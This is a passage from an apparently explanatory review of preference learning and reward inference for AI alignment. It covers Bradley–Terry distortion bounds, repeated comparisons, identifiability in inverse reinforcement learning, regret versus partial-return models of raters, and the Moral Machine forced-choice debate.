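A poor fit is more informative. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, the formula requires A to beat C by four to one. If the observed ratio is clearly different, no single set of scores can describe the raters. But a divided population can also fit the formula, for example when its votes split 50-50 on every pair.

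Checking the model's predictions on more pooled data does not help either. *Position* (2026) simulates two groups with opposite tastes and fits one model to their combined answers. The model's mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled win rates but 0.06 to 0.07 for the win rates within each group.

### How much average value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the potential damage. They define a method's distortion as the highest average value available divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1, that people answer by the Bradley–Terry formula with sharpness β, and that the number of people is unlimited. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

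(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At a sharpness of 5, this is 2.5 × 1.0067 / 0.9933, or 2.53, so even the best method may deliver only about 39% of the average value available.

One example comes very close to this limit. In this population, 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 97.5% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. People are indifferent between any two ordinary responses, so those comparisons split evenly. The special response also wins half of its comparisons, because the 2.5% choose it almost every time and everyone else is only slightly more likely to choose the alternative. Every pair therefore ties, and a method can find the special response only by guessing, even though its average value is about 0.025 and each of the others averages just under 0.01.

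The ratio makes this loss look larger than it is. The absolute difference is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and if everyone valued every response 0.5 higher, the ratio would fall to 1.03 even though their answers would stay the same. The absolute loss can be larger in other populations. At a sharpness of 5, a response that wins at least half of its comparisons with a rival can have an average value up to about 0.21 lower than the rival's.

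Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time, achieves the lowest possible distortion, 2.53. By their formulas, RLHF with no penalty for drifting from the original model has a distortion between 3.48 and 6.42. They calculate that if, 1% of the time, people choose a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1, the sharpness is about 4.6 and the lowest possible distortion is 2.34. They consider this quite reasonable for a worst case.

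The drift penalty can make RLHF much worse. Take three responses, C, D and E:

| | Value of C | Value of D | Value of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average value | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Comparisons won against C | – | 3.2% | 3.6% |

If nearly all comparisons involve C, the reward model will score E above D. This does no harm while the language model can write C. But suppose the original model almost never writes C and the penalty keeps it from learning to. Of the other two responses, it will then write E, which has less than a sixth of D's average value. Direct comparisons of D and E would have shown D winning 71% of the time, but the dataset contains hardly any.

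Gölz and colleagues prove that, with a drift penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with the sharpness. Their proof uses comparisons of responses that the original model would rarely write. They leave open how large the distortion can get when the compared responses come from that model.

### Asking each person twice

If developers record who answered and ask each person the same question twice, the two original populations no longer look alike. Assuming the two answers are independent, the results would be:

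| One person's two answers | Divided population | United population |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour A | 46.8% | 33.0% |
| One favours A, one favours B | 21.3% | 48.9% |
| Both favour B | 31.9% | 18.1% |

Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a general test. They measure how often two different people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers to the same question, then compare the two rates. Different people disagree 48.9% of the time in both populations. In the united population, people contradict themselves just as often, so all the disagreement is random error. In the divided population, they contradict themselves only 21.3% of the time, and the remaining 27.6 points reflect lasting differences between people. Saravanan and colleagues checked their method only on synthetic data that matched their assumptions.

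In the united population, the second answer also determines the average gap. It shows that everyone has the same 57.4% chance of picking A, which at a sharpness of 5 means that everyone has a gap of 0.06.

In the divided population, the second answer shows that people differ but still doesn't show which response has the higher average value. Suppose that in another population, 44% of people value A more by 1.0 and 56% value B more by 0.225. A wins 57.4% of comparisons, and the pairs of answers occur with the same frequencies as in the divided population: 46.8%, 21.3% and 31.9%. But A is ahead by 0.31 on average in this population, while B is ahead by 0.09 in the divided one. Asking twice narrows the possible range of the average gap only slightly, from between −0.09 and +0.33 to between −0.09 and +0.31.

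The assumption that answers are independent is also doubtful, because people may remember what they said a moment ago and repeat it. If everyone did so, the united population would look completely polarised, with 57.4% always choosing A and 42.6% always choosing B. In Clayton and colleagues' conjoint surveys, about a quarter of repeated choices changed within moments, so people seem far from perfectly consistent, but this does not show that their answers are independent.

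### Methods that ignore the extra answers

Collecting two answers from each person does not help if the developer adds them to the pool as separate comparisons. The win rate is still 57.4%, so the reward model is the same. Nash learning also uses only win rates, so its result is the same too.

Gölz and colleagues prove a broader version of this. They change their worst-case population slightly so that the special response narrowly loses to every other response, even though its average value is about 2.5 times theirs. Most well-regarded voting rules avoid choosing an option that loses to all the others. Any method that gives such an option no more than an equal share of the probability has a distortion of at least 2.53 at a sharpness of 5, however many comparisons each person makes. This applies to Borda, RLHF and Nash learning. A method that looked for patterns within each person's answers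 could do better.

Shirali and colleagues designed a version of DPO that uses such patterns. It needs at least two comparisons from each person, and it partly corrects for the differences between people. They also considered a developer who has an answer from every type of person for every pair of responses. In that case, a version of DPO can learn the right policy given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that any version that learns the right policy must ignore the other pairs. The developer can instead train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, but this takes more compute and storage.

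### Choosing among three responses

Developers can also learn more from a single answer by offering a third option. Suppose half the population values a long response at 1, a medium one at 0.5 and a short one at 0, and the other half has the opposite values. At a sharpness of 5, comparisons of any two responses split 50–50, as they would if everybody were indifferent. When people choose from all three, the medium response wins only 7.5% of the time, whereas it would win a third of the time if everybody were indifferent.

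*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies a general result of this kind from econometrics. Suppose a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and the weights vary from person to person. Even with infinitely many people, one choice per person between two responses does not determine how the weights are distributed, but one choice per person among three does if people choose by a multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry formula, extreme weights are rare enough, the features vary sufficiently, and the responses people see are unrelated to their tastes.

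Two-way choices can also work if each person makes enough of them. Chidambaram and colleagues note that each person must make at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, which would be impractical for a realistic reward model with thousands of features.

The researchers tested the three-way format on simulated raters with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each rater made one choice. An algorithm then sorted the raters into types and trained a model for each type.

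| Method | Accuracy, personality 1 | Accuracy, personality 2 (its opposite) | Accuracy, personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Separate models, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the opposed personalities, but the results were still far worse than when the researchers knew each rater's type. In theory, unlimited data would determine the types, but the algorithm recovered only part of that information from its sample.

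### How many repeats are enough

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies what it takes to rank responses by average value without assuming that features explain people's tastes. It assumes that the sharpness is known and that each person can compare the same pair several times, giving independent answers.

The obvious method estimates each person's gap from their own answers, limits the estimate to the possible range of −1 to 1, and averages the results. The limit creates a bias because, for someone whose true gap is 1.0, chance errors can lower the estimate but never raise it. Adding more people does not remove the bias, and the number of repeats needed to make it harmless grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking has to get right.

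One of their better methods removes the limit. If a person picks A in W out of n answers, the usual estimate of the gap is log(W / (n − W)) divided by the sharpness, which is infinite when the person always picks A. Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithm with

H(W) − H(n − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

Someone who picks A four times out of four has an estimated gap of 2.08 / 5, or 0.42. This is a poor estimate for any one person. But its expected value is the sum of the first n terms of an infinite series that adds up to the true gap, so the bias shrinks exponentially as n grows. The number of repeats needed therefore grows only with log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on that rate.

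Even with the logarithm, the number of answers needed can be large. In the divided population at a sharpness of 5, this method puts A ahead until each person has answered 21 times, even with unlimited people. With 21 answers each, its estimates of the B supporters' gap still average only 0.70, when the true gap is 1.0. Other methods could need fewer answers. With unlimited people, three answers each would in principle be enough to identify the divided population, but only because its B supporters have the largest gap that the assumptions allow.

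Aiyer and Shao also offer a randomised method that uses a constant number of answers per person on average. It uses only a few answers from most people but many from a small number of people, and it gives extra weight to the later answers.

Existing datasets don't come close to this. The January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous AI models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or about 2.7 votes each. Users write their own prompts, so few of those votes are likely to be repeats of the same question.

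### When one comparison per person reveals the average

Gölz and colleagues prove that one comparison per person cannot always reveal which response has the highest average value. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that one comparison per person is enough. The results do not contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions.

Ge and colleagues assume that every response has known features, and that how much a person values a response is a weighted sum of those features. They also assume that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, so everyone's weights have the same overall size. Finally, they assume that developers can find a pair of responses to test any trade-off between features.

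With two features, such as warmth and brevity, each person's weights correspond to a direction on a compass, where north means caring only about warmth and east means caring only about brevity. A question also has a direction, and everyone within 90 degrees of it prefers the first response. If developers change the question so that its direction turns by one degree, a narrow slice of people switches to the first response and the slice directly opposite switches away from it. The change in the win rate shows how many more people are in one slice than in the other.

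Single answers show, for every taste, how many more people hold it than hold its exact opposite. That is enough to calculate the average taste, because two people with opposite tastes cancel out, but not to show how widely tastes vary. Every question splits 50–50 whether half the population points north and half south, or half points east and half west.

Chidambaram and colleagues use this kind of population, in which half the people hold one taste and half hold its opposite, to prove that two-way choices fail to determine how tastes are distributed around the average. Their proof does not conflict with the result of Ge and colleagues, because the average taste in such a population is always zero.

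Ge and colleagues describe the distribution of people's weights by its moments. The first moment, the average of the weights, determines the average value of every response. The second moment, the average of their squares and products, shows how unequally people value a response. One comparison per person gives the first moment but not the second, so a developer who wants to avoid responses that some people love and others hate needs more data than that.

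Asking each person two different questions is enough to recover the whole distribution. If the second question is turned one degree from the original, the people who choose the first response only on the original question are all in one slice, and those who choose it only on the turned question are all in the opposite slice, so developers can count each slice separately. A single graded question, which people answer only if they have a strong preference, also works.

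| | Gölz and colleagues | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How a person values responses | Any value from 0 to 1 for each | Weighted sum of known features |
| Strength of feeling | Can differ freely within that range | Same overall size for everyone |
| Questions | Pairs from a fixed list of responses | Any trade-off between features |
| Answers | Random error, known sharpness | No error in the main proofs |
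| Average value from one comparison each | Not always recoverable | Recoverable |

The assumption about strength of feeling means that a person who cares little about warmth must care a lot about brevity, just as each Californian in Casella and Sanchez's survey had exactly 100 points to divide. This lets developers work out how strong a preference is from the trade-offs that similar people make on other questions. If some people care more about everything, one comparison from each person will not show it.

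The worst case of Gölz and colleagues has this kind of difference. Suppose there are 100 ordinary responses plus the special one, and each response is a separate feature. The size of a person's weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, is then 1 for the minority and 0.1 for the majority.

The different treatment of errors matters less. If everyone's weights are the same size and the questions cover all directions evenly, random errors weaken everyone's contribution to the average by the same factor.

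Developers can test some of Ge and colleagues' assumptions, such as whether weighted sums of a model's internal features predict people's choices. Finding natural responses for every possible trade-off is a practical problem. But error-free choices can never test the assumption that everyone's weights have the same overall size, because doubling all of a person's weights doesn't change their choices.

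### Evidence from real data

The proofs show what can happen in some population, and the examples are built to make it happen. There is less evidence from real data.

*Distributional Preference Learning* provides the most direct test, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other. The paper pools the two halves, which hides the raters' instructions from the reward model just as anonymous data hide differences between people. It then tests reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, each with one safe and one harmful response.

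| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model preferred the harmful response in a quarter of cases, which is a compromise that neither set of instructions asked for.

The paper also trains models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the features of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the pooled data, a sign that something relevant was missing. Another version, which judged each response by the low end of its range, cut the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The paper's impossibility proof still applies to these models.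 They get a range from single comparisons by assuming its shape, and a different assumption could give a different range. The experiment is good evidence that pooling can change what a model learns, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary differences of opinion have the same effect.

Shirali and colleagues looked for conflicts in opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing one of four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each answer from the share of that group that chose it. The third answer had the highest Borda score, while the fourth had the highest average value. Moderately changing how often each answer appeared in the simulated comparisons also changed which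 answer had the highest Borda score. The survey responses are real, but the values and comparisons come from a model, and the researchers selected the question as an illustration. They report similar conflicts in other Pew surveys.

None of these studies measures how often ranking by win rate gives a different order from ranking by average value among people who rate AI responses. Measuring this would require a separate measure of how strongly each rater feels, or many independent answers from the same people.

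## Checking the assumed link between choices and goals: learning rewards from behaviour

Even if one person answered every question thousands of times and never changed their mind, researchers could infer what that person wants only if they knew how wants turn into choices. This problem is separate from differences between people. The previous section mostly assumed the link between wants and choices was known, using the Bradley–Terry formula with a known sharpness. The next check is to write down the assumed link and ask whether a different goal, combined with a different way of choosing, would produce the same behaviour.

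### Many rewards, one walk

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent might take. The computer then searches for the policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) that collects the most total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), researchers instead observe a policy, assume it is the best one for some reward function, and look for that function. The method suits tasks such as driving, which people can demonstrate more easily than they can describe.

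Take a commuter who gets off a bus on a cold street and walks east to a café, the only open door, where the walk ends. At least four reward functions make this walk a best choice:

| What the commuter wants | Each minute walking east | Each minute walking west | Each minute standing still | Reaching the café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −1 | −1 | −1 | +10 |
| To get out of the cold | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
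| To go east | +1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal and found that there are many. They suggested picking one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule excludes the last row, since every walk is equally good for someone who wants nothing. But it only chooses among explanations and provides no new evidence about the commuter.

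Watching the commuter on other streets would help distinguish the possible goals. If the café were at the west end, only a commuter who likes going east would walk away from it. A heated waiting room near the bus stop would distinguish a commuter who wants coffee from one who is cold.

Some developers don't need to know the reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presented an algorithm that may never recover an expert's reward function but performs almost as well as the expert when judged by that function. Similarly, a robot can follow the commuter to the café without knowing why anyone goes there, but if the café closed, it would need to know the reason to choose where to go instead.

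### Telling goals from mistakes

So far the commuter has made no mistakes. Suppose they take a long route to the café every morning although a short cut exists. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of such behaviour into a reward function and a planner, meaning the process, with all its biases, that turns the reward function into actions. Several pairs explain the long route:

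| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Coffee as soon as possible | Plans sensibly but doesn't know the short cut |
| Taking exactly the steps the commuter takes | Always picks the best next step |
| Avoiding exactly those steps | Always picks the worst next step |
| Nothing | Takes those steps whatever the reward |
| The opposite of the first row | Acts as the first planner would if every reward changed sign |

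Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would turn that reward into that behaviour. Observing the commuter on more streets would not help here, since a planner can also specify what the commuter does on each of them. Without assumptions about the planner, a machine cannot protect itself by choosing cautiously either, because for any policy it follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

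A natural response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Every pair in the table generates the commuter's behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three middle rows come close to this minimum because they consist of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. The last row is the first with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple. These results assume a programming language in which such small operations take little space.

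Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation in the first row is much longer than the minimum. It would have to specify exactly how each bias works, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. These arguments are plausible but informal. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on them, and it alone shows that simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

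In the best-known reply, Armstrong and Mindermann themselves suggest that a few modest assumptions could be enough. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone. Suppose the commuter learns of the short cut and says, "I wish I'd known." If researchers assume that the remark is sincere, it supports the first row. Without that assumption, it is just more behaviour that the other planners could also produce.

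The argument therefore doesn't limit how well IRL can work with good assumptions. But accurate predictions of behaviour cannot show whether the assumptions are good, since all five rows predict the same steps. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of the person can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suppose that researchers have unlimited data and the right model of how people choose, and ask what remains undetermined about the reward.

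One common gap is called potential shaping. Give every place a number, its potential, and add to each step's reward the potential of the place it leads to minus the potential of the place it leaves. For the commuter, this could mean a bonus of one point for each step closer to the café and a penalty of one point for each step further away. Over any complete walk to the café, the bonuses and penalties add up to the same total, so the best route stays the same. (If later rewards count for less, the formula multiplies the new place's potential by the discount.)

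| Data | What unlimited data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| The policy of someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of someone who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with Bradley–Terry errors | Only the rewards for steps that cannot happen |
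| The same comparisons without errors | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which of them are zero |

In the last two rows, a clip is a short stretch of behaviour, and people judge it by its total reward. Comparisons with errors reveal more than comparisons without them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action always earns 0, while a gamble loses 10 half the time and wins the other half. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is better on average, but if it is worth 9, the safe action is better. Someone who never makes errors ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their comparisons of the outcomes do not show which action to take.

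If all the amounts are divided by ten and the person makes Bradley–Terry errors, they will choose the win over safety 75% of the time when it is worth 1.1 and 71% of the time when it is worth 0.9. With enough comparisons, we could tell the two values apart. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

Many of the gaps in the table are harmless if developers only want the best policy for the environment where they collected the data, because every reward function that fits the data then leads to the same policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception, as the gamble shows.

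The gaps matter more when the environment changes. Suppose an action has two equally likely results, with rewards of +10 and −10. Swapping the two rewards leaves the average at zero, so we cannot tell from demonstrations which result is the good one. If the first result later becomes 90% likely, the action has an average reward of +8 under one reward function and −8 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from data of this kind could give any value to an action once the odds of its results have changed. This could affect a robot that learns in a simulator whose physics differ slightly from the real world's. The proof relies on rewards that depend on an action's result as well as the action.

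### Two ways to judge a clip

Comparisons of clips do well in the table because its results rest on the assumption that people judge a clip by its total reward, called its partial return. The software uses this total as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues popularised this approach in 2017, and most later work adopted the same assumption.

Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. They call the shortfall regret. When an action's result involves no chance, it is

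regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the highest total reward that anyone could collect from that point on. In their example, an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. Suppose two clips both start three steps from the goal. In the first the agent takes two steps away from it, and in the second it takes two steps towards it.

| | Moving away | Moving closer |
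|---|---|---|
| Steps from the goal at the end | 5 | 1 |
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| V(start) | −3 | −3 |
| V(end) | −5 | −1 |
| Regret | −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4 | −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0 |

Under the partial-return model, people are equally likely to choose either clip, but under the regret model they choose the second 98% of the time. The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping with a scrape. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because only the scrape has reduced the reward, whereas the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

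The regret model measures the quality of decisions, regardless of luck. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

To find out which model fits better, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid-task website. Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. Each person then saw 40 to 50 pairs of clips and, for each pair, chose the clip they preferred or answered "same" or "can't tell". The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, and dropped the "can't tell" answers. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

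| Model | Average prediction error | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the errors into probabilities. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. There is more direct evidence that people look beyond the reward in a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started.

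The better fit mattered most when data were scarce. With about 180 answers or more, reward functions learned under either model always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, that model did worse than random driving.

These results all come from one game, in which the researchers told people what to value. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. The researchers designed the game to make this difficult, but it will be even harder for raters who cannot see everything that matters.

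### Why the wrong model often works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why software built on partial return has worked so well if people judge clips by regret. In the two-clip example, people choose the second clip 98% of the time, so the software infers that it contains four more points of reward. Each clip has two steps, so the inferred reward for a step towards the goal is two points higher than for a step away, although the true reward is −1 for both.

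The software has learned the advantage of each step, which is how the step compares with the best one available. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that maximises these numbers still goes to the goal. They equal the true rewards plus potential shaping, with V as the potential, so the mistake falls into one of the harmless gaps described by Skalse and colleagues. It can even speed up training, because the agent can tell immediately from each step's score whether the step was right.

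If the clips in each pair are equally long, adding the same constant to every step's reward changes none of the comparisons, but it can change how the agent behaves. Suppose the software learns rewards of +1.5 and −0.5 instead of 0 and −2. A step away followed by a step back now earns one point, so the agent will pace back and forth forever. A constant that is too low can instead make an agent end a task it should continue.

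In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that treats the learned advantage as a reward with one that takes the step with the highest advantage. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better by checking whether the best loop, a path that returns to its starting point, earned or lost points.

The same constant causes trouble even if people do follow the partial-return model. Rewards of −1 and +1 per step predict identical choices between equally long clips, yet the first makes an agent seek the goal and the second makes it avoid the goal. Skalse and colleagues reach a more favourable result because they allow comparisons of clips of different lengths. The 2023 paper's remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with every further step earning zero. This brings the constant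 close to the right value but does not determine it exactly. The 2022 paper proves that if people follow the regret model and the software assumes it too, unlimited comparisons always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies.

In chatbot training, a clip is usually a single response, so its partial return is that response's reward. Developers then train the model to maximise the score of each response separately, ignoring the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this makes more sense if the scores are advantages, which already take into account what is likely to follow a response. The code is the same whether the scores are treated as rewards or advantages, but their meaning differs. Suppose raters favour a clarifying question because they expect the user's reply to lead to a better answer. If developers reuse the reward model in a product where users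 cannot reply, it may still give the question a high score.

### Training people to fit the model

When people's choices do not match the software's assumptions, developers can change the software or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with the delivery game. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group steered towards one of the two models.

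| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for both |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes | Regret only; worse for partial return |
| Teach it in one game and test in another | 10 | Yes | No | Yes, for both |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change | Yes, for both |

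The researchers judged the last column from performance curves, without a significance test. In the rewording experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" and the other groups saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Neither new wording significantly moved people towards the model it was meant to encourage, and one moved people towards a different model. In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place.

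Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This claim is believable in the game, where everyone had learned the same dollar amounts and the researchers could compare the learned rewards with the true ones. Developers who ask people about their own values have no known true rewards to compare with.

Whether the training repairs the measure depends on what the data is meant to measure. If that is the reward at each step, asking about immediate outcomes clarifies the question, like telling survey respondents whether to report income before or after tax. The software can then work out the long-term consequences itself, but if it predicts them less well than the raters do, the data loses useful information the raters had. If the data is meant to measure what people prefer all things considered, the answers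 to the new question measure something else, because raters can no longer object to where a path leads.

Closer agreement with the model also doesn't guarantee a better measure. People taught to calculate partial return followed that model more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's identification problems, which remain even when people follow it perfectly. Developers who train raters therefore need a check that the training did not influence, such as whether the raters approve of what the finished system does.

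### Reporting the range of possible rewards

Researchers can also report which reward functions remain plausible instead of picking one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, do this for language models. They trained six small models, each with up to about a billion parameters, to produce less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' behaviour. For each prompt, they paired a response from the trained model with one from the original model and treated the trained model's response as preferred.

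The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text and that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the preferences. It starts with a wide range of possible weights centred on zero, then updates the range over five rounds of data using Bayes' theorem. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the range narrowed in every round. The reward estimates were also less certain for text that differed from the training data, and an auditor could use that uncertainty to see where not to rely on the reward.

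Bou and colleagues then used the average of the plausible rewards to train the original model. When trained on the average from the first round, the model exploited flaws in the reward. It avoided toxic words but wandered off topic, repeated itself and stopped abruptly. Training on averages from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

The reported range covers only reward functions that fit the method's assumptions. It narrows partly because sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. If the software assumed that the trained model always favours the worse response, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's minus-sign example, the same data would produce an equally narrow range around the opposite reward.

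## Checking the answer options: the Moral Machine and other forced choices

The methods described so far take the answer options as given. The next check is whether those options let people express their actual view. A forced choice gives raters no way to answer "neither", and many users of the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars, could not express their view.

### Forty million choices about whom to spare

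The Moral Machine website shows visitors scenarios in which a car with failed brakes cannot save everyone. In one, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer in each of thirteen scenarios per session. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report 39.61 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories, in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018).

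The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers measured each feature's influence with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is also used in candidate-choice surveys. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Participants also strongly favoured humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They tended to spare people of high social status, and had weaker preferences for women over men and fit people over unfit ones.

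Awad and colleagues treated these preferences as evidence of what the public expects, though they did not say that cars should follow them. In 2017 a German ethics commission had proposed that cars never distinguish between people by personal features such as age. The researchers wrote that this rule clashed with a strong public preference for sparing the young, and warned policymakers to expect a backlash when a car sacrificed children.

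### Adding a third answer

Perhaps many visitors wanted cars to ignore such features. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested this in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program driverless cars, and randomly gave each person one of two versions of the questions. One version offered two answers, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other added a third, treating the lives of both groups equally.

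When people had to choose, 87.7% saved women. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did.

Because the assignment was random, the two groups should be alike, and their percentages can be combined. Sampling error aside, at least 85.6% of people would save the women if forced to choose but would prefer that the car treat both sexes equally. These views are compatible because the forced answer shows how someone would break a tie. It misleads only if a researcher reads it as a wish for cars that favour women.

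The question also described the potential victims only by sex, which may be why the forced answers were so lopsided. On the Moral Machine, where the accidents differed in other ways too, the preference for sparing women was weak.

### The wording of the third answer

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that visitors to the Moral Machine website could not state a preference for equality. They point out that a visitor who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it when choosing, since every scenario differed in at least one other respect. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that some visitors used age only because the website made them choose.

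Their main objection is that the first two answers mention killing and the third does not. Someone could describe the third policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording on 843 Americans, saying that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues note that support for the equal option was 16 to 27 points lower with this wording on half of the questions. Part of the drop could reflect different participants, because the original wording went to broadly representative samples in two countries and the new one to an American online panel. With the new wording, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex.

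Bigman and Gray also described two cars to another 993 Americans. One used only features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, and the other used personal features as well. Of these respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. But this question also offered only two answers, and neither fit a person who wanted cars to use age but not sex or social status.

### Half a million sliders

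The reply also presents unpublished data from the original website. After their thirteen decisions, visitors could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each of the nine features should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. More than 99% of those who saw the page, 585,531 people, moved at least one slider.

The slider responses confirmed four strong preferences: for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was equality, which fits the weak effects in the original data. The only clear mismatch was for social status, where people's choices had favoured high-status characters but the most common slider setting was equality.

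Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made. This makes the result for status more convincing, because equality was the most common setting even though people's earlier choices had pushed the starting points away from it. But it makes the result for age less convincing, because people may move a slider less far than they would have from a neutral start. The pattern was the same among people who had moved the relevant slider, but they may still have moved it too little.

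### What "equal" asks a car to do

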